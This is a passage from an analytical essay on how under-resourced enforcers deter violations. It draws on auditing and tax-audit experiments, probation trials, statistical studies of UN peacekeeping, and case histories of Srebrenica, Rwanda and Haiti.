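It's unclear which part of the reform mattered most, because the parts were introduced as a package. Each part would probably be weak alone. An auditor who is paid a higher fee but never checked can keep the money or pass some of it back to the client, and one who is checked but still needs plants to rehire it profits from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. This evidence isn't experimental, though, because every auditor in the treatment group became eligible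 at the same time.

An enforcer with few resources can use a small number of trusted checks to improve a much larger number of reports. The colleges rechecked one reading in five, and auditors had to be careful with all of them because they did not know which ones would be rechecked. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300. They warn that the gains might shrink over time if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

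The reform did not stop plants from avoiding auditors altogether. In both groups, around three in ten plants submitted no report in a given year, although the law allows the board to close them for it. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that did not report. In every audit market the researchers knew of, the audited party hires its auditor directly, a conflict of interest that also matters for outside auditors of AI developers.

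### Income that someone else reports

A tax office can learn what people earn without an audit if employers and banks report it, and Denmark collects most of its information on incomes this way. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment in which the Danish tax authority took a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed tax returns. It thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning them that it might audit their next return.

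The audits found almost no cheating on income that a third party had also reported. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts evasion on such income at between 0.2 and 0.9 per cent. Kleven and colleagues found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. People who had been audited or sent a warning letter declared more of this self-reported income the next year. Neither the audits nor the letters changed the income that third parties reported.

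The deterrence condition explains the difference. When an employer has already reported someone's wages, a computer can compare the figure with the tax return, so p × b is close to 1 for every employee before any auditor gets involved, and a threatening letter can hardly raise it. For a plumber paid in cash, the chance of detection may be a few per cent, and a letter can make it seem many times higher.

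These results bear on the dispute between the enforcement and management schools. According to NBER, advanced economies have little tax evasion mainly because third-party reports make cheating hard, and much less because taxpayers object to it morally. If taxpayers had a general propensity to comply, as Chayes and Chayes assume states do, we would expect a smaller gap in evasion between income reported by third parties and income reported only by taxpayers.

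Nobody randomised third-party reporting itself, so people with a lot of self-reported income may differ from employees in other ways, including their attitude to taxes. Auditors can also miss income that left no record, such as when an employer and a worker agree to hide part of a wage, so the true rate of evasion on wages may be higher than the measured one. The letters are stronger evidence because they were sent at random, which makes differences between people unlikely to explain the change in what they declared.

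Automatic reporting gives a tax office with few auditors near-certain detection for most income and lets it send the auditors to the rest, where they make a difference. It works best when the third party reporting the income gains nothing from underreporting. Warning letters are even cheaper, but they work by changing taxpayers' beliefs about the probability of detection, and taxpayers will eventually notice if the office sends letters every year and audits nobody.

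### Certain punishment or severe punishment

An enforcer that can't punish often may be tempted to punish harshly, which uses up capacity and makes punishment rarer still. A jail with 1,000 days of space can hold ten people for 100 days each or 500 people for two days each. In *Swift and Certain Punishment*, a commentary on American crime policy, Hahn (2025) therefore argues that most cities rely too much on severity and too little on certainty. He cites estimates that 10 per cent more imprisonment reduces crime by 1 to 2 per cent, while 10 per cent more police officers reduce it by 5 to 10 per cent. Even if an officer costs twice as much as a prison place, he says, the officer is better value.

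Part of the benefit may come from things officers do besides making punishment more likely, such as calming a fight before it becomes a crime. Evidence on where police patrol is more relevant to under-resourced enforcement, because a city can move its patrols without hiring anyone. Hahn cites Braga and others, who reviewed 65 studies and found that concentrating patrols in high-crime places reduced crime there. He also credits Operation Ceasefire in Boston, which warned known gang members that violence would bring immediate consequences, with a 63 per cent fall in youth homicide. Boston did not assign the warnings randomly, so other causes may have contributed to the fall.

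Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, report a randomised trial of Hawaii's HOPE probation programme with 493 probationers. Under ordinary probation, people could fail drug tests or miss appointments many times before a judge sent them to prison, sometimes for years. Under HOPE, a judge warned probationers that every violation would lead to a short stay in jail almost at once, and officers tested them for drugs frequently and at random. Over a year, police arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for new crimes, against 47 per cent of the comparison group. The HOPE group failed 13 per cent of its drug tests, and the comparison group failed 46 per cent.

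A larger trial, also randomised, did not reproduce these gains. It included more than 1,500 probationers in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports no significant overall reduction in arrests compared with ordinary probation.

Critics of HOPE take this as a sign that quick punishment does little about addiction and the other causes of reoffending. They think the first result may have owed a lot to local conditions in Honolulu, including the unusual commitment of Steven Alm, the judge who created the programme. Supporters reply that results depend on how each court runs the programme and on what it replaces. The point about what it replaces fits the theory, because raising the share of violations punished to nine in ten changes much less if a court already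 punishes six in ten than if it punishes one in ten. But supporters could use the same reply to excuse almost any failed replication unless someone measures how certain punishment was both before the programme and under it.

Hahn, who does not discuss the replication, defends HOPE as a form of triage. He writes that most participants comply or fail only once, so the authorities can identify the few who need treatment or prison. That could be useful even if the programme does not reduce arrests. But it is a more modest claim than deterrence, and a court would have to compare the savings with the cost of all the tests and hearings.

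HOPE is an awkward model for a body with few resources, because promising to punish every violation requires enough officers, court time and jail space to keep the promise in the first weeks, when violations are likely to be most common. A court that could not do this for everyone might start with a small group, as dynamic concentration recommends, but the four-county result is a reason to doubt how much deterrence this would achieve. Overall, these trials support certainty over severity less strongly than the first HOPE result suggested. They provide stronger support for independent auditors and automatic reporting.

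### Subjects who could not expel the inspector

The subjects of these experiments were all firms or individuals under a working state. In the year before the auditor trial, the Gujarat board cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants in the study. The Danish tax authority could demand payment, and a judge in Honolulu could send a probationer to jail the same day. No plant or taxpayer could expel the enforcer or veto its decisions.

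The trials therefore measured what better detection achieves when a serious response is already likely, at least for the worst offences. Suppose an auditor visits every year and b rises from 0.35 to 0.86, about the improvement in Gujarat. If the authorities act on 70 per cent of findings, the chance of punishment rises from 0.25 to 0.60. If they act on only 2 per cent, it rises from 0.007 to 0.017, which would deter almost nobody. A government with a protector on the Security Council is closer to the second case, as is an armed group in a region the state does not control.

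Access also differs in international politics. Targeting works if inspectors can visit the most suspicious site, but that is the site a government has most reason to close. Independent auditors can report only on those who let them in, as the missing reports in Gujarat show, even though the state there could shut factories down. Automatic reporting probably transfers best to international politics. Satellite images and foreign suppliers' sales records resemble an employer's wage report because the suspected party does not produce them and cannot easily stop them.

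## Statistical studies of peacekeeping

Diplomats and commanders choose where to send peacekeepers for their own reasons, not at random, so it is harder to tell whether missions deter violence than it would be in a randomized trial. But the peacekeeping data cover the kind of violator the trials left out, one who can shoot at the enforcer, block its fuel or order it to leave.

Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the quantitative research and concluded that peacekeeping reduces violence despite its well-known problems. They think the more pressing questions are how, when and why it works. For a mission short of troops or equipment, those answers matter more than the average effect.

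### The selection problem

Peacekeeping missions tend to go where the risk of violence is highest, so simply comparing places with and without peacekeepers can wrongly suggest that peacekeepers cause violence. Suppose that in a normal month armed groups attack in 10 per cent of districts without UN troops, and would attack in 40 per cent of the districts with troops if the troops were not there. If the troops halve that risk, attacks still occur in 20 per cent of their districts, twice the rate elsewhere.

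*In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng 2025) divided Africa into squares of about 55 kilometres a side and followed them from 1994 to 2020. In the raw figures, squares that hosted UN peacekeepers at some point had a fatal clash or attack in 19 per cent of years, compared with 6 per cent for the other squares. These figures exclude thousands of squares that had neither peacekeepers nor fatal conflict, and including them would have lowered the second figure.

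The bias can also make peacekeepers look more effective than they are. Zeng cites earlier work showing that peacekeepers tend to arrive after the fighting has peaked and to settle near major towns, and finds that they are less likely to go where violence is extreme. If a commander sends troops after an unusually bad month, the next month will probably be calmer whatever the troops do, and a before-and-after comparison will include that drop in their estimated effect.

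Researchers try to reduce these biases in several ways. Matching compares each place that received troops with a similar place that did not. A fixed-effects model compares each place only with itself at other times, so permanent features such as remoteness don't affect the comparison. Many studies relate this month's troop numbers to next month's violence, because an attack can't cause a deployment that came before it. An event study aligns places by the date troops arrived and checks whether violence was already rising or falling before then.

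None of this accounts for information that commanders have but researchers lack. If a commander moves a company because of a rumour that a militia is gathering, the coming attack in a sense caused the deployment, but no dataset records the rumour.

### Troop numbers and troop quality

Early studies examined whether war resumed. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep the Peace?* (2004), the political scientist Page Fortna studied civil wars since the Second World War. She established where peacekeepers tended to go, then adjusted for how difficult peace was to maintain there. She found that peace lasted longer where peacekeepers were present. She also found that small, lightly armed observer missions helped, even though they could not have stopped an army that wanted to fight.

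Using monthly data on sub-Saharan Africa up to 2008, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013) found fewer killings of civilians where the UN had more troops and more police.

*Better peacekeepers, better protection?* (Haass and Ansorg, 2018) extended this approach to 70 conflict episodes in Africa and Asia between 1991 and 2010, and added a measure of troop quality because large missions sometimes achieve little. The UN had over 9,000 troops in the Central African Republic in September 2015 but did not prevent the killing of 75 civilians that month. Amnesty International reported major gaps in the troops' training and equipment, and a member of the force's staff said that several of the armoured vehicles they needed to respond to gunfire were out of service.

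Haass and Ansorg measure troop quality by the annual military spending per soldier of the countries that supply the troops, weighted by how many each sends. In their model, raising this spending from zero to about $115,000 cuts the expected number of civilians killed from 21 a month to about 4. (The article gives the spending in millions of dollars per soldier, but the figures are plausible only as thousands.) Increasing the number of troops has a slightly larger effect. They also simulate adding 1,000 French and 1,000 British soldiers to a mission like the one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in June 2002, which lowers expected deaths from about 15 a month to about 5.

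Haass and Ansorg's estimates shrink under a stricter comparison, in which each conflict is compared only with itself at other times. The coefficient for troop numbers drops by about three-quarters and the one for quality by about half, though both still point to fewer deaths. Much of the apparent benefit of a large force therefore comes from differences between conflicts, which may have other causes. In all five versions of the model, conflicts with more UN police had more killings. The police are unlikely to have caused these killings, and the UN probably sends them to places that are dangerous in ways the model does not capture. The same could be true of troops.

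The quality measure also depends heavily on a few rich contributors. In April 2004 the UN mission in Côte d'Ivoire had 1,572 personnel, 182 of them French. The mission's average on this measure was about $28,500 per soldier, but it would have been about $8,000 without the French. France also had its own force in the country at the time. Some of the apparent effect of better soldiers inside a UN mission may therefore come from French troops and diplomacy outside it.

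### What a base adds

To see whether violence fell near the peacekeepers, researchers divide countries into grid squares and record which ones have a base. Country-level studies can't show this.

In *Deploying to Protect*, Phayal and Prins (2019) used yearly data on deployments in Sudan, South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Côte d'Ivoire. They found that military units went to violent areas and that harm to civilians there fell almost immediately. They used a fixed-effects model and tracked population changes through night-time light, because both soldiers and killings are more common where more people live.

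In *International Peace*, Nomikos separates the effect of a base from the effect of the number of soldiers there. He relates peacekeepers' presence in one month to outbreaks of communal violence (fighting between local groups) in the next. Considered alone, a base lowers the chance of an outbreak in its square by 0.8 percentage points. Once the model includes the number of soldiers and the distance to the nearest base, the figure drops to 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. Each additional 1,000 soldiers in the square lowers the risk by 0.7 points, and each 100 kilometres from the nearest base raises it by 0.5 points.

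He uses these estimates to predict how widespread communal violence would have been in December 2015 in the countries with the five largest missions. With no peacekeepers within 1,000 kilometres, violence is predicted to break out in 5 to 15 per cent of squares. Peacekeepers in a neighbouring square lower this by about 5 percentage points, which halves the rate everywhere except Darfur. With 5,000 soldiers in a square, the predicted rate is indistinguishable from zero everywhere except Darfur.

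The prediction for neighbouring squares makes the benefit of a nearby base seem larger than it is, because it compares a base next door with one more than 1,000 kilometres away and assumes that risk rises steadily over the whole distance. A mission under financial pressure faces smaller choices, such as whether to close a post when the next one is 100 kilometres further away. By the same estimates, closing it adds about half a percentage point to the monthly risk. That effect is modest for any one place, but it matters over several years and many villages. Nomikos warns that his evidence shows only associations, and that combining data from several countries makes his estimates less precise.

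He also argues that peacekeepers work better when local people think they are impartial, and expects troops from former colonial powers and neighbouring countries to struggle. In his data, African troops from outside the region were associated with fewer outbreaks, but troops from the same region were not. The estimates for Western troops are too imprecise to support any conclusion. His argument complicates the advice to send better-equipped soldiers, because the French troops in Haass and Ansorg's simulation would be well equipped but might not be trusted. The two studies measure different kinds of violence, so both could be right. A militia planning a massacre may fear a well-armed force whatever it thinks of France, but two villages in a land dispute need peacekeepers they both trust.

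### Rebels and governments

The best-known study of local bases, by Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson (2019), covered every African mission with a mandate to protect civilians between 2000 and 2011. It found that rebels were less likely to attack civilians around UN bases, but it found no such reduction for government forces. Missions were also less likely to deploy to areas where government forces were the ones killing civilians. Phayal and Prins similarly found that, in areas without clashes between the army and rebels, peacekeeping units responded more to rebel attacks on civilians than to government ones.

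Host-state consent is a likely explanation. A mission that confronts the army risks losing the government's cooperation, so the government can expect a weak response even when peacekeepers see everything its soldiers do. Rebels lack this protection because they have no consent to withdraw. In terms of the deterrence condition, the same base creates a similar probability of detection for both sides but a much lower probability of response for the government.

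Fjelde and colleagues suggested that governments respond to political consequences, which apply nationwide, while rebels respond to military consequences where they operate. If so, comparing grid squares with and without peacekeeping bases is a poor way to study governments. If a government restrained its army everywhere because a UN mission was in the country and reporting to the Security Council, killings would fall equally in both kinds of square, and the comparison would show no effect.

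Country-level studies should be able to detect whether UN missions restrain governments, but they disagree. Bara and Hultman (2020) linked missions to fewer killings by governments between 1993 and 2016, while Kim and Sandler (2022) linked them only to fewer killings by rebels. The evidence that local bases restrain rebels is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that missions do or do not restrain governments.

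More recent data show a similar imbalance in where missions send help. Hultman and Corsant-Colat (2025), in *Being Present Where It Counts*, followed African missions with protection mandates month by month from 2012 to 2022, again in squares of about 55 kilometres. They looked for every time a mission opened a base or added troops to an existing one. The more civilians armed groups had killed in a square over the previous six months, the more likely the mission was to reinforce it. Missions also responded to killings by government forces, but less strongly. Earlier work had not found this response, and Hultman and Corsant-Colat think the difference may arise because they counted reinforcements as well as new bases. It may be easier to add a company to a base the government has already accepted than to ask for a new site.

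They found only 398 reinforcements over the whole period, about three a month across all the missions, and think this is probably far below the number of times threats to civilians increased. Even after the worst rebel violence, the modelled chance of reinforcement was only a few per cent. A rebel commander who had watched this pattern would have little reason to expect an attack to bring more troops. The count leaves out patrols and temporary bases, so missions may have been more active than it suggests. It also can't include attacks that a well-placed base prevented.

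The mission in the Central African Republic adapted to changes in violence, but with a delay. When attacks on civilians concentrated in the central south in 2017, the mission eventually enlarged its bases there, and it later opened new ones as violence moved. Hultman and Corsant-Colat consider the mission relatively responsive, but large parts of the country still had no permanent base, and armed groups often regained control where there were few peacekeepers.

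### Fewer outbreaks, but not fewer deaths

Most of these studies examine a single measure of violence, but Zeng examines two, the chance that a square has any fatal violence in a year and the number of people who die there. The chance of violence drops by 10 percentage points in the year peacekeepers arrive and by 20 points ten years later. Deaths do not clearly fall. They may drop by about 15 per cent in the first year, but this estimate could be due to chance, and they are significantly higher eight to ten years after the first deployment.

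The fall in outbreaks is probably smaller than these estimates. A reduction of 20 percentage points exceeds the average risk in the squares concerned, which was 19 per cent, so it is possible only if the risk without peacekeepers would have been well above average. Zeng measures the change from the year before peacekeepers arrived. The likelihood of conflict had been rising until then, so some of the later fall may be a return to normal.

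Zeng explains the contrast by arguing that peacekeepers can discourage people from starting a fight but can do little once a serious one begins, because their mandates, rules of engagement and capacity limit the force they can use. Another possible explanation is that peacekeepers mainly prevent smaller clashes, which would reduce the number of violent places much more than the number of deaths. Both explanations are consistent with a mission that deters people who have little to gain from violence but not those who have a lot to gain.

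Many peacekeepers have left by the time deaths rise. Among squares with one continuous deployment, 63 per cent had peacekeepers for less than five years. The rise could mean that violence resumes when deterrence ends, or that missions leave for reasons related to worsening conditions. Zeng can't fully separate the two, since withdrawal depends partly on the conflict. In 2023, for example, the UN ended its mission in Mali after the government withdrew its consent.

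Zeng also examines the effect of giving existing peacekeepers more authority. In 2013 the Security Council authorised a brigade in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo to attack armed groups, chiefly the rebel movement M23. Compared with other squares, total deaths around the UN's bases fell by about 22 per cent, and deaths in fighting that did not target civilians fell by about 31 per cent. Estimated deaths in attacks on civilians rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. Zeng attributes the falls mainly to the new mandate, because the bases stayed where they were and the additional troops had not fully arrived by the end of the period studied.

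The evidence for this effect is thin. It comes from four quarters of data and about a dozen squares with bases, and the two reductions are significant only at the 10 per cent level. The brigade also fought beside the Congolese army, whose own performance may have changed. If the estimates are right, a mission can become more effective against armed groups without adding bases, but civilians may not be any safer in the short run.

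### UN missions beside other forces

UN peacekeepers often serve in the same country as troops from the African Union, the European Union or a single state such as France. Kim, Chae and Sandler (2025), in *Do non-UN peacekeeping operations work in conjunction with UN peacekeeping troops*, asked whether the presence of these other troops makes UN troops better at protecting civilians. They used monthly data on 20 conflicts in 12 African countries between 2000 and 2020, covering only periods when a UN mission was present.

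Kim and colleagues found that larger numbers of UN troops were associated with fewer killings by the government when another force was in the country, but with more when there was no other force. International forces, mostly from Europe, strengthened the effect, while the benefit from African regional forces was much smaller or absent. They found no such benefit against killings by rebels.

This finding appears to conflict with the studies of local bases, which found that the UN restrains rebels but not governments. Kim and colleagues suggest that two missions together can put more political pressure on a government, whereas rebels seldom accept international authority. A government that relies on French soldiers to fight its enemies also has a reason to avoid embarrassing France. Researchers have no data on where the non-UN forces were based within each country, so they could have missed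 a local effect on rebels.

The size of the benefit is very uncertain. When an international partner is present, having about 3.7 times as many UN troops reduces government killings by 0.6 deaths a month in the main model, but by 8.7 in a version that uses matching. In one comparison in the study's appendix, UN troops working alone also reduce government killings, so the contrast between missions with and without partners depends partly on the choice of sample.

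A division of labour could explain why partnerships work. In 2003 the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not keep the peace in Ituri province. The EU sent a French-led force, Operation Artemis, which secured the town of Bunia and its refugee camps, where more than 5,000 civilians had already died. The UN mission could then return to aid and reconstruction. Schumann and Bara (2023) found that UN troops reduced battlefield deaths more when a non-UN force was present. They found less evidence that the UN helped its partners in return, and in some circumstances non-UN troops increased battlefield deaths.

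These studies record whether two forces were in the same country in the same month, but they don't measure coordination itself, such as whether the commanders shared intelligence or agreed who would respond to an attack. A capable partner may supply some of the response that an under-resourced mission can't provide, but it has its own interests and can leave when those interests change.

### Reasons for doubt

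Kocher (2014) re-analysed the data on peacekeeping and civilian deaths in Africa and reported no reliable effect. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon replied in 2015. Results in this field can depend heavily on a few extreme events, above all the Rwandan genocide of 1994. In Zeng's data, squares with peacekeepers had on average 15 times as many deaths from attacks on civilians as other squares, largely because of Rwanda. Haass and Ansorg left Rwanda out for this reason and still found that more troops went with fewer killings. Their finding is somewhat reassuring, but it is not a fully independent check because they followed the same basic method as the study Kocher criticised.

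The UN Protection Force in Bosnia did not prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, and Costalli (2014) concluded that it failed to reduce violence locally between 1992 and 1995. Hultman and Corsant-Colat note that missions since 2000 with explicit mandates to protect civilians have done better. The comparison suggests that a mission's authority and purpose matter as well as its troop numbers, though the wars also differed.

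Peacekeepers may also displace violence instead of preventing it. Suppose armed groups kill ten people a month in each of two neighbouring squares. The UN opens a base in one, and the groups move four of those killings to the other. The square with the base now has six deaths a month and its neighbour fourteen. Comparing the two squares would suggest that the base greatly reduced killing, although the total hasn't changed. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens, but two results suggest that displacement doesn't explain all of the measured reduction in violence. Nomikos finds less communal violence in squares closer to a base, and country-level studies, which also count deaths that moved from one district to another, find fewer deaths in total.

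Finally, according to Hultman and Corsant-Colat, most studies of local effectiveness leave out the last ten years, when conditions became harder and attacks on peacekeepers remained common. Their own data run to 2022 but show only where missions went, not whether violence then fell. Since then, violence has escalated in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, both in the provinces where the UN mission remains and in South Kivu, which it left in June 2024.

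These estimates come mostly from missions that grew, moved or wound down as the conflict or the politics changed. None comes from a cut made to save money, like the one in South Sudan in 2026. Such a cut removes soldiers while the threat stays the same, and everyone can read about it in advance. If peacekeeping is also subject to enforcement swamping, researchers can't tell from past deployments how far a mission can shrink before a crisis overwhelms it.

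### A small presence and a large one

The studies support small missions for one task and large ones for another. The observers Fortna studied helped after a war had stopped, when both sides had some reason to keep the peace but each feared that the other would cheat. Observers mainly make violations more likely to be noticed. That can be enough after a ceasefire, because the injured side can punish a violation itself by going back to war, without relying on the UN.

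Civilians facing a militia have no army to retaliate with, so they depend on the peacekeepers' own response. The evidence suggests that larger forces protect them better. Haass and Ansorg found that UN troops consistently reduced killings but UN observers did not. Hultman and Corsant-Colat cite several studies in which local deployments had to be fairly large before they protected anyone. Bigger contingents can patrol more often and further from base. But protection also depends on how active the soldiers are and how they deal with armed groups.

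A mission with few soldiers has to decide whether to spread them out. Suppose it has 1,000 soldiers and can either station them all in one square that already has a base or open ten posts of 100, each of which brings a different area 100 kilometres closer to a base. On Nomikos's estimates, the single large garrison would lower the monthly risk of communal violence by 0.7 percentage points in its own square, while each of the ten small posts would lower it by nearly 0.6 points in a different area.

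This arithmetic favours thin coverage only as long as nobody challenges the posts. Nomikos's model assumes that every additional soldier has the same effect, so it can't detect a minimum size below which a post is useless, and the studies Hultman and Corsant-Colat cite suggest that one exists. Closeness to a base may also be a proxy for other things, such as better roads or a stronger local administration. Short-range patrols in Darfur went no more than about 25 kilometres from base, so soldiers at a post can hardly have deterred violence 100 kilometres away by patrolling. Scattered posts therefore look easiest to justify where the danger is a local dispute that an outsider can calm. Against an organised force that has already decided to attack, the evidence favours fewer, stronger bases, with working vehicles and orders that allow soldiers to use them.

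## Peacekeeping missions too small for their task

Statistical studies estimate what peacekeepers achieve on average, but only official inquiries and field reports sometimes show what an armed group had seen or believed when it decided to attack. The missions in Bosnia, Rwanda, Haiti and South Sudan all had too few people for the work the Security Council gave them, and each left some evidence of how armed groups tested it.

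### Srebrenica

In April 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica a safe area. Bosnian Serb forces had surrounded the town, which was full of Bosniac (Bosnian Muslim) refugees. The Council soon gave five other places the same status, and in June it told UNPROFOR, the UN force in Bosnia, to deter attacks on all six. Secretary-General Kofi Annan pointed out in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999) that the June resolution avoided the words "protect" and "defend" and linked the use of force to self-defence.

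UNPROFOR's commander estimated he would need about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks through strength. The Council authorised 7,600, which officials called the light option. The resolution's sponsors had already objected to a similar estimate of 32,000, and at first none of them offered soldiers, though Britain and France later sent the largest contingents. The light option relied on NATO aircraft to make up the difference. UN officials also told UNPROFOR that its power to deter would come mostly from its presence, the same idea behind the base at Abiemnhom three decades later. After the resolution, Bosnian Serb gunners kept firing about 1,000 shells a day into Sarajevo, another of the safe areas.

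By early 1995 a Dutch battalion had about 600 people in Srebrenica, half of them infantry, to watch a boundary of some 50 kilometres. A typical observation post had seven soldiers. Between 1,000 and 2,000 Serb soldiers with tanks and artillery besieged the enclave, and they weakened the battalion further before they attacked. From February they blocked its fuel, so the Dutch patrolled on foot. From late April they refused to let soldiers return from leave, which reduced the battalion by another 150 people.

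In May and June Bosnian Serb forces took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage elsewhere in Bosnia. On 3 June they attacked an observation post on Srebrenica's southern edge. The Dutch commander asked for NATO aircraft, but his request never reached UN headquarters in Zagreb, and the post surrendered. A larger attack began on 6 July. The commander asked for aircraft that day and apparently again on 8 July, and both times staff officers in Sarajevo discouraged him. The crew of a second post withdrew on 8 July without firing. By the evening of 9 July the Serb forces held 30 Dutch soldiers and were a kilometre from the town.

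The UN then made its first specific threat, telling the Serb command that NATO would strike if Serb forces attacked a blocking position of about 50 Dutch soldiers south of the town. The Serbs tried to go around the position. Annan thought the wording of the threat may have led them to believe that aircraft would defend the peacekeepers but not the Bosniacs. When Serb infantry appeared above the town on the evening of 10 July, the Dutch fired flares and shot over their heads for about an hour, and the infantry withdrew behind the ridge. NATO aircraft struck the next day, too late to save the town. Serb forces then killed thousands of men and boys.

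Serb documents obtained after the war appear to suggest that the attack began with limited aims and that the Serbs decided to take the whole enclave only after advancing more easily than they had expected. Serb officials from the area gave the same account, adding that the Serbs went on to the town once they judged UNPROFOR unwilling or unable to stop them. Those officials had an interest in sharing the blame with the UN, but the documents and the timing support their account. The UN garrison had been weak for two years, and a strong response in the first days would at least have given the attackers a reason to stop where they had planned to.

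Events elsewhere in Bosnia also suggest that the expected response mattered more than the number of soldiers. Annan, who was in charge of UN peacekeeping at the time, wrote that the threat of air power had worked "with some effect" around Sarajevo and Goražde in early 1994, when UN ground troops could not have stopped an assault there either. He conceded that he and his colleagues were wrong to declare repeatedly that they would use aircraft only as a last resort. By doing so, they publicly announced a low r in the deterrence condition.

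A firm response in June might only have postponed the attack on Srebrenica. Annan also concluded that emptying eastern Bosnia of Bosniacs was a central Serb war aim, so the Serbs had a great deal to gain from taking Srebrenica. Better detection would not necessarily have helped. At Žepa, a neighbouring safe area, the Serbs publicly announced their advance beforehand and still took the town.

A weak mission can also hinder other defences, so it should probably not disarm people it can't defend. On 6 July the Bosniac commander asked for the weapons his men had handed in under a 1993 agreement to demilitarise the town. The Dutch refused, and a superior officer later defended the refusal by saying that it was UNPROFOR's job to defend the enclave. Annan called the decision particularly ill-advised, given how unwilling UNPROFOR was to use force itself. Returning the arms might not have saved the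 town, because the Bosniacs had hardly any heavy weapons.

### Rwanda

The Security Council created the UN mission in Rwanda (UNAMIR) in October 1993 to help carry out a peace agreement between the Hutu-led government and the mainly Tutsi rebels of the Rwandan Patriotic Front. The Council authorised 2,548 soldiers, fewer than their commander, Roméo Dallaire, had first wanted. They were also short of vehicles and ammunition.

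In January 1994 an informant told the mission that militias were hiding weapons in the capital, Kigali, and registering its Tutsi residents. He also said they planned to kill Belgian soldiers so that Belgium, which supplied the mission's best-equipped unit, would withdraw. Dallaire proposed to seize the weapons, but UN headquarters forbade it because officials thought a raid would exceed the mandate.

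On 7 April, the day after unknown attackers shot down the president's plane, Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers assigned to guard the prime minister. Belgium withdrew its contingent. On 21 April, with massacres under way across the country, the Council cut the mission's authorised strength to 270, although Dallaire kept around 450. The informant had accurately described the plan, which was to exhaust the willingness of the mission's backers in Brussels and New York to accept casualties, a much easier task than exhausting its ammunition.

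The clearest evidence that even a small guard could deter comes from a technical school in Kigali. About 2,000 people had taken refuge there, guarded by some 90 Belgian soldiers, while militiamen who already intended to kill them waited outside. On 11 April the soldiers left to help evacuate foreigners, and within hours the militia and Rwandan troops killed most of the refugees.

The few hundred peacekeepers who stayed after April continued to guard sites including the Amahoro stadium, the King Faisal hospital and the Hôtel des Mille Collines. By some estimates they sheltered 20,000 people or more, while about 800,000 people died across the country. Shells killed some of those sheltering, and foreign pressure on the Rwandan army also helped to protect the hotel. The soldiers probably protected people partly by making guarded buildings less convenient targets than the many unguarded ones.

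In May the Council reversed itself and authorised 5,500 troops. In late July, after the rebels had won the war and ended the genocide, the mission still had only about 550 soldiers, including those who had stayed since April. In 1999 an independent inquiry for the UN, led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, concluded that the mission had lacked resources and political commitment. Dallaire has long argued that about 5,000 well-equipped soldiers could have prevented much of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman replied that the killing went too fast for troops from abroad to stop most of it, even if governments had decided to send them as soon as they understood what was happening. His objection applies less to the troops the Council withdrew, who were already in the country when the killing began.

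### Haiti

Kenya led an international force that began arriving in Haiti in June 2024 to help the police fight armed gangs. The Security Council had authorised the force, but it was not a UN peacekeeping mission and depended on voluntary contributions. Planners envisaged 2,500 personnel, but the force had about 1,000, according to the Associated Press' *First foreign troop in new gang suppression force lands in Haiti* (2026). A Kenyan patrol might force a gang to fight or retreat, but only the overstretched Haitian police could arrest suspected members.

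The gangs tested the force mainly by continuing their attacks elsewhere. In October 2024, a little over three months after the first Kenyan police landed, the Gran Grif gang killed at least 70 people in the town of Pont-Sondé, about 100 kilometres from the capital by road. UN officials estimated that gangs controlled some 80 per cent of Port-au-Prince when the force arrived, and the usual estimate had risen to 90 per cent by the time its successor began to deploy. These figures are rough, and Haitian police put gang control at over 70 per cent in April 2026. But the estimates show no sign that the force pushed the gangs back. It is also hard to say that the force's weakness encouraged the gangs, because they had been expanding since the murder of President Jovenel Moïse in 2021.

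On 30 September 2025 the Council approved a replacement, the Gang Suppression Force, with up to 5,550 members and powers of arrest. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained (The Rio Times, *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant*, 2026). The force's head, Jack Christofides, said in January that the first contingents would arrive in April and deployment would be complete by October (Diario Libre, *Fuerza contra pandillas afirma que ya opera en Haití para apoyar seguridad*, 2026).

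Governments promised soldiers faster than they sent them. By April 2026 they had offered more than the 5,500 people the UN wanted, but had paid only $59 million of the more than $200 million they had pledged, according to 24 Chasa's *Нова международна мисия срещу престъпни групировки в Хаити набира подкрепа*, a Bulgarian version of an Associated Press report. By then the UN's envoy expected the full force to arrive between autumn and the end of the year. At the end of October the United States publicised an airlift of 600 tons of equipment, but troop numbers still lagged far behind, according to The Rio Times' *Haiti Anti-Gang Force Gets 600-Ton Airlift* (2026). For a year the gangs knew that a stronger force was coming but had not yet arrived. This could have tempted them to seize ground early or persuaded them to bargain, and nobody seems to have established which effect was larger.

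The Gang Suppression Force, whose mandate has been extended to March 2027, is now on the offensive with the Haitian police. In November 2026 the police reported killing at least 54 suspected gang members in two days in Martissant, at the southern entrance to the capital, and the force reported raids in several other places. Nearly all of these results come from the forces themselves, and the police have not said which areas they have retaken. Six forces are fighting the gangs, including private contractors, Salvadoran troops and about 10,000 Haitian police, according to a *Haitian Times* article reposted in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (Carroll, 2026). It will therefore be hard to attribute any change in gang behaviour to one of them.

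Death counts also cannot show whether enforcement deters violence, because enforcement itself kills people and can raise the total either way. More than 2,400 people died in violence between December 2025 and February 2026, 23 per cent more than in the previous period, but over 1,300 of them were suspected gang members, and anti-gang operations also killed at least 138 civilians.

### The UN's cash shortage

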